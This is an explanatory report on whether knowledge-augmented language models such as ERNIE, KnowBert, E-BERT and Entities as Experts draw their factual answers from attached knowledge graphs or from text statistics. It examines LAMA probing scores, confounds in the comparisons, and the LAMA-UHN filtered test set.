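# Do knowledge-augmented language models take their factual answers from the attached resource or from text statistics?

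## The question, the LAMA test and the two rival explanations

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each word is at a given place in a text. Most current models predict the next word. Most of the early work on this question concerns BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in hidden words in a sentence. Developers set the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training it on a very large body of text. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from those weights alone.

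A knowledge graph stores facts as explicit records. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define one as a set of entities *E*, a set of relation types *R* and a set of triples (*s*, *r*, *o*), where the relation *r* links the subject *s* to the object *o*. An example is (Dante, born in, Florence). Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, is a large public knowledge graph that volunteers maintain.

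Language models and knowledge graphs have nearly opposite faults. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) lists four weaknesses of language models: they invent facts, give no clear account of their sources, go out of date, and rarely produce complete lists. When asked which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America, one model named a man who never won the award, another included a laureate born in Italy, and a third answered that there were none. The correct answer is Manuel Blum, who was born in Venezuela. A knowledge graph returns everything it holds on a query, with a traceable origin, and an editor can correct it in a minute. But it covers only a tiny fraction of what people have written down, and most users cannot write the formal queries it needs.

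A knowledge-augmented language model has a source of knowledge in addition to its ordinary training on text. This attached resource may be a knowledge graph, a set of entity vectors (lists of numbers that stand for people, places and things), a memory of facts, or retrieved documents. Developers either build it into the model during training or let the model consult it when answering.

The resource may be transparent on its own, but the answer comes from a network that has also trained on a great deal of text. When the model answers "Florence", the graph may have supplied the answer, or the model might have given it without the graph. Someone who corrects a wrong birthplace in the graph expects the model's answer to change, but it will not change if the model was answering from its weights.

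### How LAMA works

Much of the early evidence comes from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They built it to measure how many facts ordinary language models, with no attached resource, pick up from text. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it.

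LAMA's facts come from four sources. Google-RE is a collection of about 60,000 facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia; LAMA uses its places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx, the largest part and the one that most later papers report, contributes Wikidata triples for 41 relations, with at most 1,000 triples for each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts, such as that ravens can fly. Petroni and colleagues also took 305 questions that make sense without an accompanying passage from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

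Each fact then becomes a cloze question, a sentence with a blank. For Google-RE and T-REx, the researchers wrote one template per relation, such as "S was born in O", then filled in the subject and blanked out the object to get "Dante was born in ____". For ConceptNet, they took an existing sentence containing both subject and object and blanked out the object. They rewrote the SQuAD questions by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

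The answer must be a single token, meaning one unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a common word. Longer answers would have required extra settings for generating them, which would have made the models harder to compare. A larger vocabulary also makes the test harder, because the correct word has to outrank more candidates. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, while ELMo, an older model, has about 800,000. Petroni and colleagues therefore made every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

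The main score is P@1, the share of questions on which the correct token comes first. Where a question has several correct answers, the researchers remove the others from the ranking before scoring. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, spell out how the average is taken, first within each relation and then across relations. In simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$\text{P@1} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_m}{n_m}\right)$$

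for *m* relations, with *n* standing for the number of test facts in a relation and *c* for the number of those on which the model's first choice is correct. Every relation thus counts equally, however many facts it has.

The table below gives the 2019 scores in percent. The "best fixed answer" column shows the scores of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for the relation, regardless of the subject.

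| Fact source | Facts | Relations | Best fixed answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx varied widely by type of relation. It was 74.5 percent on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3 percent on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with". For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that extracts triples from sentences. They gave it sentences known to state the test facts and generous help in matching names. It scored 33.8 percent on T-REx, barely above BERT-large, and 7.6 percent on Google-RE, below BERT-large.

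Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT-large recalls facts at a level competitive with such systems, and that language models trained on ever more text might become "a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases". They regarded the scores as a lower bound, since a better-worded template might have drawn out more facts. They also warned that although BERT led on Google-RE, this "does not mean it does so for the right reasons", because it could have picked up which objects go with which subjects from co-occurrence alone. Later work has borne out this warning.

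LAMA is still in use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 40.3 percent on it without supporting text, while a counterpart trained on text with anonymised names scored 3.8 percent.

### Two sufficient explanations

None of the models in the 2019 table had a resource attached. Researchers later gave the same test to models that did, and those models' correct answers could come from either the resource or text statistics.

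The test facts are in the training text. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia, and for T-REx the way the dataset was built ensures this overlap. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues used software to identify entities in Wikipedia abstracts, and recorded a Wikidata triple when its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. One variant also accepted a sentence that mentioned only the object, provided the article was about the subject. They matched 11 million triples to 3.09 million abstracts. Crowd workers who checked a sample found that the text stated the triple in 88 to 97.8 percent of cases, depending on the variant. Google-RE and SQuAD also come from Wikipedia, and only ConceptNet lacks an explicit link to it.

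A BERT model with Wikidata attached might be asked where Dante was born. "Florence" is in both the Wikidata graph and BERT's training text. Either source would be enough to produce the answer, so the two are confounded, and a correct answer alone is no evidence for one over the other.

The problem has grown worse with newer models, which have trained on far more text. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, put questions about films and sport, written in March 2024, to three Qwen models with no resource attached. On films, accuracy rose from 24.4 percent for a model whose training text ended in June 2023 to 34.3 percent for one ending that October, and to 43.9 percent for one ending in mid-2024. On sport it doubled, from 16.2 to 32.7 percent. The newest model was less than half the size of the others, and its rating on a general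 leaderboard was only 6.7 percent above the oldest model's. The models differ in more than their training dates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of newer text. But the oldest model scored close to zero on questions about fast-changing facts, as one would expect if accuracy depends mostly on exposure to the text. A team that attached the same graph to each model in turn could therefore report steady progress even if no model used the graph better than the one before.

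### Several ways to be right without the resource

A model can get an answer from text in several ways. Three of these rely on regularities that can produce a correct answer even if the model never learned the fact. In this report, "text statistics" refers to these three regularities together.

A model can sometimes guess a fact from a name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have stored the writer's birthplace, or it may only have associated Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. They examined 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, all of which previous studies had treated as recall of facts. Of these, 510 probably rested on a shallow cue of some kind, and 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have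 memorised them.

Guessing from answer frequencies requires no information about the subject. In the training data that Zhong and colleagues used, 72 percent of the triples for the relation "continent" have the answer Antarctica. They fitted two simple classifiers, without a language model, to Wikidata triples that do not appear in LAMA. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and got 17.3 percent of LAMA's T-REx questions right. The other also used the words in the subject's name and got 24.6 percent right, compared with 31.1 percent for BERT-base.

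That shows how much of the test can be answered by guessing, but not that BERT answers it that way. To test this, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving prompts such as "____ was born in ____". The probabilities BERT-large gives for the second blank are its prompt-only distribution. In more than half of the relations, this distribution correlated above 0.6 with the model's predictions when the subject was shown. Cao and colleagues also built a second test set with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4 to 16.5. Its five most frequent predictions per relation still accounted for 52 percent of the questions, although the five most common answers now covered under 8 percent. Some of the fall in P@1 may have another cause, since balancing the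 answers brings in rarer ones, about which BERT may have learned less. That would less easily explain why its predictions remained concentrated on a few answers.

Co-occurrence does involve the particular subject. A model that has often seen "Toronto" near "Canada" may give Toronto as the capital. The same habit produces a correct answer when the word most often seen with the subject happens to be the right one. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, measured how much BERT-type models rely on such words. They blanked out a factual word in a Wikipedia sentence, hid some of the remaining words, and recorded how far the correct word fell in the model's ranking, measured as the average drop in one divided by its rank. For BERT-large, the drop was 0.41 after hiding the nearest words, 0.18 after hiding those that most often accompany the answer,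 0.16 after hiding those that actually determine the fact, and 0.10 after hiding random words. The gap between 0.18 and 0.16 is small, but it was wider in most of the other models and went the same way in all of them.

A model can also learn a fact from text, rather than just which words tend to appear together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on invented facts, for instance that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One training text stated the facts outright, while the other conveyed them indirectly, through passages in which the right answer appeared no more often than wrong ones. Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B then answered every direct question correctly. On two-step questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the version trained on plain statements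 scored 38.8 percent and the other 92.5 percent. Models trained on the plain statements also assigned "Copperton" almost the same probability after "the capital of Andoria is not" as after "the capital of Andoria is".

LAMA contains only direct questions, so it cannot distinguish a properly learned fact from a guess. A properly learned fact is real knowledge, but it is parametric knowledge that did not come from the attached graph. Showing that a model did more than guess therefore does not show that it used the graph.

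### What it would take for the resource to be the source

A workable criterion is that an answer comes from the resource if changing the resource would change the answer. A stricter version requires the model to give whatever value the changed resource states. These criteria lead to four quantities, measured on the same questions: accuracy with the true resource, accuracy with no resource, accuracy with an altered resource that states something false, and the follow rate, which is the share of questions on which the model gives that false value.

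The following numbers are invented. A model with a graph attached answers 100 questions.

| Quantity | Result out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct with the true graph | 80 |
| Correct with no graph | 72 |
| Correct with the altered graph | 70 |
| Follows the altered graph | 10 |

Suppose these totals include 70 questions that the model answers correctly with the true graph, the altered graph or no graph. It answers another eight correctly only with the true graph, and repeats the falsehood when the graph is altered. It answers two more correctly with the true graph or no graph, but repeats the falsehood when the graph is altered. It gets the remaining 20 wrong every time, with answers that match neither graph. A paper that reported only the first row would show a graph-based system with 80 percent accuracy, although only ten of the 80 correct answers depend on the graph. The eight-point gain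 over no graph leaves out the two questions for which either the graph or text statistics would have been enough.

The table includes the follow rate because an altered graph can lower accuracy without the model adopting the graph's values. If accuracy had fallen to 40 while the follow rate stayed at 10, then 30 answers would have gone wrong without changing to the graph's value, and the most likely explanation would be that the odd input had disturbed the model.

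The criterion has a gap, because a model might copy from the graph when the graph agrees with its weights and ignore it when they clash. The 70 stable answers would then have been copied from the graph without depending on it, and no count of right and wrong answers would reveal this.

Real measurements can look like the invented ones. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six current models questions based on Wikidata and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. The average was 0.627 with the right piece of the graph in the prompt, 0.299 with none, and 0.231 with a piece that belonged to another question. With the wrong piece, the models averaged 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all of the remaining score came from the weights. This design can't measure a follow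 rate, because an unrelated piece of the graph contains no rival answer.

The wording of the prompt can also affect scores more than the resource does. When Canedo supplied no facts but told the models to use only the facts provided, the score dropped from 0.299 to 0.035. An earlier version of the experiment had included that instruction only in the runs with the graph, which made the graph look harmful on longer questions, and Canedo retracted the finding. How often models give a document's answer is just as sensitive to wording. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 98.2 percent of the time when told that it had previously said something else. Gemini's rate was also near 100 percent with that prompt, but fell to 11.8 percent when the request was framed differently.

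Few studies measure all four quantities. Researchers have studied the question by comparing scores, removing guessable answers from test sets, counting occurrences in the training text, altering the resource, and testing facts that only one source can supply. Others have taken measurements inside the network or tried to score how much each passage contributed to an answer.

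## How knowledge is attached to a model, and what the LAMA scores of such models show

Researchers first compared the LAMA scores of BERT or a similar model with and without an attached resource, and attributed the difference to the resource. That inference is sound only if the two models are otherwise alike, and most ways of attaching knowledge also change the network's design or the text it has trained on.

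### Entity vectors and entity memories

Neural networks compute with vectors, and a common way of turning a graph into vectors is a method called TransE. It gives every entity and every relation a vector, then adjusts them until the subject's vector plus the relation's vector comes close to the object's. For a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*), the distance to keep small is

$$d(s,r,o)=\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert$$

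After training, the vector for Dante plus the vector for "born in" should lie near the vector for Florence.

*ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) feeds such vectors into BERT. The vectors were computed from 24.3 million Wikidata triples about five million entities and then kept fixed. Software finds the names in a sentence and matches each to a Wikidata entity. ERNIE's six lower layers process only the words, as BERT's do. The six upper layers multiply a word's vector and its entity's vector by separate matrices, add the results, and compute a new vector for each from the sum. These matrices start out random, so ERNIE was trained for one further pass through English Wikipedia, on BERT's usual tasks and on matching words to their entities.

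*Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) introduced KnowBert, which adds a single component near the top of BERT-base. For each possible name in the sentence, a fixed lookup lists up to 30 candidate entities. The component scores the candidates against the context, averages the vectors of the plausible ones, and adds the average to the name's vector. Every word in the sentence can then use the enriched vector through attention, the operation by which a network weighs information from other positions. One version uses Wikipedia entities, another uses WordNet (a graph of English word meanings), and a third uses both.

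In ERNIE and KnowBert the entity vectors remain in a separate table after training, so an engineer could replace a vector. But no entry records a fact such as where Dante was born, so correcting a fact in the graph means recomputing the vectors. Zhen, Shang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* that the model then needs retraining too if it learned to use the vectors during its main training.

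Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, left BERT's weights alone and converted the entity vectors instead. They began with Wikipedia2Vec, a method that places words and Wikipedia pages in one vector space. Many words have a vector both there and in BERT, so the researchers could fit the matrix *W* that best converts one into the other:

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{x}\;\lVert W\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{Wikipedia2Vec}}(x)-\mathbf{v}_{\text{BERT}}(x)\rVert^{2}$$

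The sum covers the words that the two vocabularies share. The same matrix then converts the vectors of Wikipedia pages, which have no counterpart in BERT. The main version of E-BERT inserts the converted vector for the actor Jean Marais's page into the question just before his name. BERT needs no further training, so anyone can replace a vector without changing the network. Correcting a single fact, such as a birthplace, is still hard because a page's vector doesn't store each fact separately.

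In *Entities as Experts*, Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020) built the table of vectors into the network as a memory. After four layers, the model computes a query vector for each name in the sentence and compares it with about a million entity vectors. It averages the 100 closest, giving better matches more weight, adds the result to the sentence's vectors, and continues through eight more layers. The entity vectors start as random numbers, and the model learns them along with its other weights by filling in names hidden in Wikipedia text. Wikipedia's hyperlinks show which entity each name refers to. The set of entities can't grow after training, and the memory contains no readable facts that someone could edit.

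### Graph facts as a training signal

Other methods use the graph to shape the weights during training. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with nearly the same design. KEPLER has no table of entity vectors. It processes the opening section of an entity's Wikipedia article and uses its own output as the entity's vector. Its training loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds two graph terms to the usual loss for predicting hidden words:

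$$L = L_{\text{words}} - \log\sigma\big(\gamma-d(s,r,o)\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(d(s'_i,r,o'_i)-\gamma\big)$$

Here *d* is TransE's distance, *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* is a fixed margin. The graph terms shrink as the distances of true triples fall below the margin and those of false triples, which have a random subject or object, rise above it. The graph contained 20.6 million Wikidata triples. After training, these triples remain only through their effect on the weights, so changing a triple means training again.

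Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *CoLAKE*, also started from RoBERTa, but put triples in the input. For each entity that a Wikipedia sentence mentions, they attached up to 15 of its Wikidata triples to the sentence. They then hid 15 percent of the combined words, entities and relations, and trained the model to restore them. This format lets a user supply new triples after training. Sun and colleagues tested this with entities not seen in training. The test was separate from LAMA and required the model to predict the relation between two entities.

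In *K-ADAPTER*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) froze the larger version of RoBERTa and trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, to name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. The training set had 5.5 million sentences covering 430 relations. An engineer can remove the adapter to recover the original RoBERTa exactly, but can't edit individual facts inside the adapter.

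### The published scores

The table below gives P@1 in percent. Poerner and colleagues tested the first three models on Google-RE and T-REx combined. The other rows come from each model's own paper and cover only T-REx. The last column gives the score that the same paper reports for ordinary BERT of the same size.

| Model | Base model | Base model's score | Score with resource | BERT of the same size |
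|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | BERT-base | 29.2 | 30.4 | 29.2 |
| KnowBert (Wikipedia and WordNet) | BERT-base | 29.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| E-BERT | BERT-base | 29.2 | 36.2 | 29.2 |
| CoLAKE | RoBERTa-base | 24.7 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| K-Adapter | RoBERTa-large | 27.1 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| Entities as Experts | BERT-base design, retrained | 29.7 | 37.4 | 31.1 |

Every model in the table scores higher than its base model. On Google-RE, CoLAKE also scores 9.5 against its base model's 5.3, and K-Adapter scores 7.0 against 4.8. Wang and colleagues report that KEPLER scores higher than a comparable RoBERTa on nearly every part of LAMA except ConceptNet. On this reading, attached knowledge seems to have helped all six models.

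In the last column, CoLAKE scores 3.7 points below a plain BERT with no graph, even though CoLAKE's own graph contains 21 million triples. K-Adapter is 4.8 points below BERT-large, and KEPLER also scores well below BERT-base.

### What else differs between the models

RoBERTa's low scores are odd, since it usually does better than BERT on other language tasks. The CoLAKE and K-Adapter teams both suspect its vocabulary, which is built from bytes and may split proper names that BERT keeps whole. Switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base lowers the T-REx score by 7.8 points, while CoLAKE's graph training recovers 4.1, so the choice of base model matters almost twice as much as the graph. The K-Adapter team noticed the gap and left BERT out of the rest of its LAMA comparison.

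The models' lists of possible answers also differed in length. BERT-base scored 31.1 on T-REx with Petroni and colleagues' list of about 21,000 tokens, and 32.5 with Sun and colleagues' list of roughly 18,000. The shorter list probably explains most of that rise. Poerner and colleagues tested ERNIE and KnowBert with about 18,000 tokens and BERT with about 21,000, and they acknowledge that this should favour ERNIE and KnowBert. ERNIE's lead over BERT is 1.2 points, so the shorter list could account for all of it.

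KnowBert leads BERT-base by 2.5 points on the full test, but not on questions whose subject is among the roughly 470,000 Wikipedia entities for which KnowBert has a vector. Poerner and colleagues scored those questions separately: KnowBert and BERT-base both score 32.0, and ERNIE scores 30.4. If the vectors supplied the answers, KnowBert's lead should be largest on these questions. Its advantage on the full test instead seems to come mostly from subjects for which it has no Wikipedia vector. The shorter answer list or the additional training could produce this pattern.

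Additional training is hard to rule out as an explanation for the scores of most of these models. ERNIE, KnowBert and CoLAKE were all trained on more Wikipedia text, which contains many of the test facts, while the base models in the table were not. For *KEPLER*, Wang and colleagues controlled for this by also training RoBERTa further on the same text without the graph terms and comparing KEPLER with that version. This control matters because training choices alone can change LAMA scores substantially. Févry and colleagues trained a network with BERT-large's design and no entity memory on their own Wikipedia data, hiding mainly names. It scored 24.4 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 17.4 for the original BERT-large, but only 12.4 on ConceptNet, compared with 19.2.

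A further problem with K-Adapter is that its 5.5 million training sentences come from T-REx, as do most of LAMA's questions. Some overlap between an attached graph and the test is necessary, because a graph can't supply a fact it lacks. But K-Adapter trained on Wikipedia sentences containing both subject and object, not just on the triples, and models also learn co-occurrence from such sentences. Its training task was to supply the missing relation between two visible entities, so it never had to produce the object. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training data may explain why K-Adapter scores slightly higher than CoLAKE on T-REx (29.1 to 28.8). K-Adapter also builds on a larger model, which makes that comparison even harder to interpret.

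The K-Adapter paper tested whether the extra weights alone would help by using an adapter without knowledge training. On an entity-typing task, this adapter scored 76.2, the same as RoBERTa, while the trained adapter scored 77.5. This is reasonable evidence that the training matters, but the paper did not include the untrained adapter in its LAMA test. Even if it had, the comparison would not show whether the triples or the sentences made the difference, because the trained adapter received both.

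### Gains without stored facts

A resource might help a model just by settling which entity a name refers to. "Darwin" can be a naturalist or an Australian city, and a model that can tell them apart has an easier task even if it receives no facts about either. Rosset, Xiong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020). They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch and a second model, KALM, with the same network layers on the same 30 billion tokens of web text. KALM added only an entity label on each name, taken from a dictionary that maps names to their most popular meaning, and a second training task of predicting the next entity. It had no stored triples or ready-made entity vectors, and the researchers used a graph only to choose some of the wrong answers for the second task.

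On T-REx, the smaller GPT-2 scored 15.7 and the smaller KALM 26.0, while the larger models scored 20.3 and 28.1. The smaller model's gain of ten points exceeds every gain in the table above, although GPT-2 scores are not comparable with BERT's. KALM's entity vectors also add some 420 million parameters, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of the labels. KALM did little for Google-RE, where the smaller model's score fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Still, a large improvement on T-REx does not require a graph that contains the answers.

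KnowBert provides a similar hint. Peters and colleagues tested it on 90,000 Wikidata facts they selected, such as who founded which company. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. BERT-base scored 0.09, the Wikipedia version of KnowBert 0.26, and the WordNet version 0.22. WordNet describes how words relate in meaning and is unlikely to contain facts about company founders, yet attaching it produced about three quarters of the gain that the Wikipedia entities did. The BERT models had been trained further on the same text as KnowBert, so exposure to that text is not an obvious explanation for the gains.

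### A better-matched comparison

*Entities as Experts* comes closer to a controlled experiment, because Févry and colleagues trained several versions of their model on the same Wikipedia data, removing one component at a time.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | T-REx | Google-RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT design, same data, no entity vectors | 110 | 29.7 | 9.2 |
| Entity vectors at the output only | 366 | 31.8 | 9.2 |
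| Entity memory, without hyperlinks to guide it | 366 | 30.0 | 8.4 |
| Full model | 367 | 37.4 | 9.4 |

The second version has almost as many parameters as the full model and is also trained to identify entities. It has a table of entity vectors too, but cannot use them when it predicts a word. Giving the network access to the table halfway through adds 5.6 points on T-REx. Without hyperlinks to guide the network to the right entry, the memory adds almost nothing. Different text, a different vocabulary or a larger network can't explain these differences. The Google-RE score hardly changes, and a third of that test's answers are dates, for which the memory has no entries.

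When asked which early aviator flew in a plane named Jason, the model matched "Jason" to the hero of Greek myth and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson. The match retrieved the wrong memory entry, and the model gave an answer from Greek myth that still fit the theme of flight. This error would be expected if the model's answers depend on the memory, although one example can't show how often they do.

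These results are good evidence that the memory contributes to the answers on T-REx. But the memory's contents come from Wikipedia text, so the contribution could still come from text statistics. In a further test, Févry and colleagues filled the memory with the TransE vectors that ERNIE uses and kept them fixed. With 200,000 entities and shorter training, this version scored 30.8 on T-REx, against 32.4 for vectors of the same length that the model learned from text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 24.2 against 30.9.

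Fixed vectors can't adapt to the rest of the network, which puts the graph at a disadvantage. A fairer test lets the model keep adjusting the TransE vectors during training. That version scored 31.9 on T-REx and 30.6 on TriviaQA, still slightly below the version that started with random vectors. In this network, 24 million Wikidata triples gave the memory no advantage over what the model could learn from Wikipedia.

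### When the resource comes from text

E-BERT raises the same issue more clearly because it leaves BERT unchanged, so its entity vectors must account for the whole gain of seven points. Those vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns by predicting words from neighbouring words, pages from the pages they link to, and words from the entity they accompany. None of these three tasks uses a Wikidata triple, and the third in particular measures co-occurrence between an entity and words.

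When asked for the native language of the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, BERT answers "Italian", presumably because of his surname, while E-BERT answers "French". The entity vector evidently corrected the error, so the answer comes from the resource by the criterion of whether changing the resource would change the answer. But the vector may well produce "French" because that word is common near Ceccaldi's name in Wikipedia. In that case, E-BERT's answer still depends on a text statistic, though a better one than BERT's.

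Similarly, an earlier project learned KnowBert's Wikipedia vectors from the text of Wikipedia's descriptions, without any graph. Peters and colleagues also tried vectors from Wikidata relations in early experiments, and report that these "did not improve results". Of the systems that add entity vectors for Wikipedia's people and places, only ERNIE takes them from a graph of facts, and it has the smallest gain in the table. The systems differ in too many other ways for this to show that text makes better vectors than a graph. But because E-BERT and Entities as Experts don't take their vectors from a graph, their LAMA scores, the highest in this group, are not evidence that models draw on knowledge graphs.

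Even for ERNIE, comparing scores can't establish whether the factual answers come from the attached resource or from text statistics. Later researchers tested this more directly by repeating the training of both ERNIE and K-Adapter with false or random facts.

### Retrieval and current systems

Today's systems more often leave the model's weights unchanged and give it text when a question arrives. A search component selects passages, and the model answers with them in its input. The resource is then an ordinary collection of documents that anyone can edit without retraining the model.

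Févry and colleagues list some early scores of this kind on TriviaQA. GraphRetriever, a system with 110 million parameters that extracts its answers from retrieved passages, scored 55.4 percent. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters and no access to documents, scored 42.3. GraphRetriever's 13-point lead, with one hundredth of the parameters, suggests that the passages accounted for much of its accuracy. Yet T5 rose to 53.3 after extra training in filling in likely answers, such as names, in Wikipedia text. This closed most of the gap, so the size of a lead over a model without documents depends as much on that model's training as on the documents. GraphRetriever can only answer with a phrase from a passage, but its choice among the phrases may still depend on its weights.

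Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review how developers now connect graphs to large language models. Some teams use new forms of the older methods, either writing graph facts into the training text or adding small adapters to a frozen model. Systems such as G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG search an existing graph at question time and pass a small relevant portion to the model. GraphRAG first uses a language model to build the graph by extracting entities and relations from a set of documents, then summarises groups of related entities. ToG2 and HybridRAG retrieve from both a graph and ordinary documents, so a correct answer could come from the graph, the documents or the model's weights.

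Other systems use the graph after the model has answered. KGR, for example, extracts the factual claims from a draft answer, checks them against a graph, and has the model revise any that fail the check. Because the model writes the draft without the graph, comparing the draft with the revision shows which answers the graph changed.

Retrieved graphs are easier to change than entity vectors, but not always easy. According to Wang and colleagues' review, GraphRAG needed 281 minutes to process one million tokens of documents with GPT-4. Because processing takes so long, most such systems work from a snapshot and must rebuild the whole graph after even a small change to the documents. A newer system, EraRAG, sorts new material into existing clusters and cuts update time by 95 percent. If a team has corrected a document but not yet rebuilt the graph, the graph still contains the old fact. A wrong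 answer may then come from the graph, even though it seems to come from the model's weights.

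## Test sets with the guessable answers removed

A subject's name that suggests the answer helps a model guess a fact, but makes no difference to looking the fact up in a graph. Removing the guessable questions should therefore lower an ordinary model's score more than that of a model that takes its answers from an attached resource. Poerner and colleagues built a test on this principle to compare BERT with ERNIE, KnowBert and their own E-BERT.

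### Filtering out helpful names

A language model can sometimes guess a person's native language from their name. BERT-base correctly answers French for the actor Jean Marais, but Jean is a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, it answers Italian. It gets one of the two questions right but may have guessed both answers from the names. It also answers Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all of them French-speaking actors. ERNIE gets Ceccaldi and Demazis right but still answers Spanish for Lopez and English for Alane.

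LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", consists of the Google-RE and T-REx questions that pass two filters. The first filter deletes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". It removes 12 percent of all questions, but 81 percent of those about manufacturers.

The second filter covers questions about people's birthplace, place of death, nationality and languages. It splits a person's name into words and inserts each word into a sentence for BERT to complete, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". The sentence asks for a city or country instead where the relation requires it. If the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the question. For example, it deletes the question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because BERT's top three languages for "Nilsson" include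 Swedish, although those for "Tommy" do not. The filter deletes 58 percent of all the questions on native language.

The table gives P@1 in percent. E-BERT-replace is a variant of E-BERT that replaces the subject's name in the question with the entity vector.

| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
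| KnowBert | 31.7 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| E-BERT | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

ERNIE's lead over BERT grows from 1.2 points to 4.5 when the guessable answers are removed. If ERNIE were merely better at guessing from names, its lead should have shrunk. Its shorter answer list could explain the original lead, but is probably too small an advantage to explain the new one. So ERNIE seems to have an advantage over BERT that doesn't depend on the name. That advantage could come from the graph, but it could equally come from ERNIE's extra training on Wikipedia.

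The E-BERT rows are easier to interpret because both versions use BERT's weights unchanged. BERT and E-BERT-replace practically tie on the full test, but E-BERT-replace is eight points ahead on LAMA-UHN. Its input leaves out most names, and its score hardly changes when the questions with helpful names are removed. This is good evidence that the filters mainly remove questions whose answers can be guessed from names. If they had removed the easier facts instead, E-BERT-replace's score should have dropped as BERT's did.

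E-BERT, which sees an entity's name as well as its vector, scores 7.1 points higher than the vector-only E-BERT-replace on the full LAMA test and 2.9 points higher on LAMA-UHN. So the model still used names with a resource attached, and a good part of its record score on LAMA came from them.

KnowBert's results are more ambiguous. On questions about subjects for which it has a Wikipedia vector, it tied with BERT on the full test but leads by 25.1 to 22.8 after filtering. This is some sign that the vectors help when names no longer give clues to the answer. However, KnowBert's lead on these questions is smaller than its 4.4-point lead on LAMA-UHN as a whole, which is odd if the vectors are responsible. But ERNIE's lead also shrinks on these questions, from 4.5 points to 2.1, although ERNIE has vectors for ten times as many entities. A more likely reason for the smaller leads is that these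 subjects are better known, so BERT has learned more about them from text.

### What the filters distort and what they leave in

The second filter uses BERT's own associations, so it deletes the questions that BERT could guess from a name but keeps those that only another model could guess. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to BERT. The first filter only compares spelling, so it doesn't have this bias. ERNIE's lead is 3.2 points after the first filter alone, so the bias can explain at most 1.3 of the 3.3 points by which the lead grows. Researchers have since used LAMA-UHN on much newer models, and a model whose name associations differ from BERT's may be able to guess more of the remaining answers from names.

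The filters also delete questions with helpful names while keeping those with misleading ones. In the quiz, deleting the question about Marais and keeping the one about Ceccaldi would cut the contestant's score from 50 percent to zero, even if the contestant had known that Marais spoke French. BERT's nine-point fall therefore doesn't measure how many answers it had guessed. Some of the deleted questions may have tested facts BERT had learned, and in some of the remaining ones the name points to a wrong answer.

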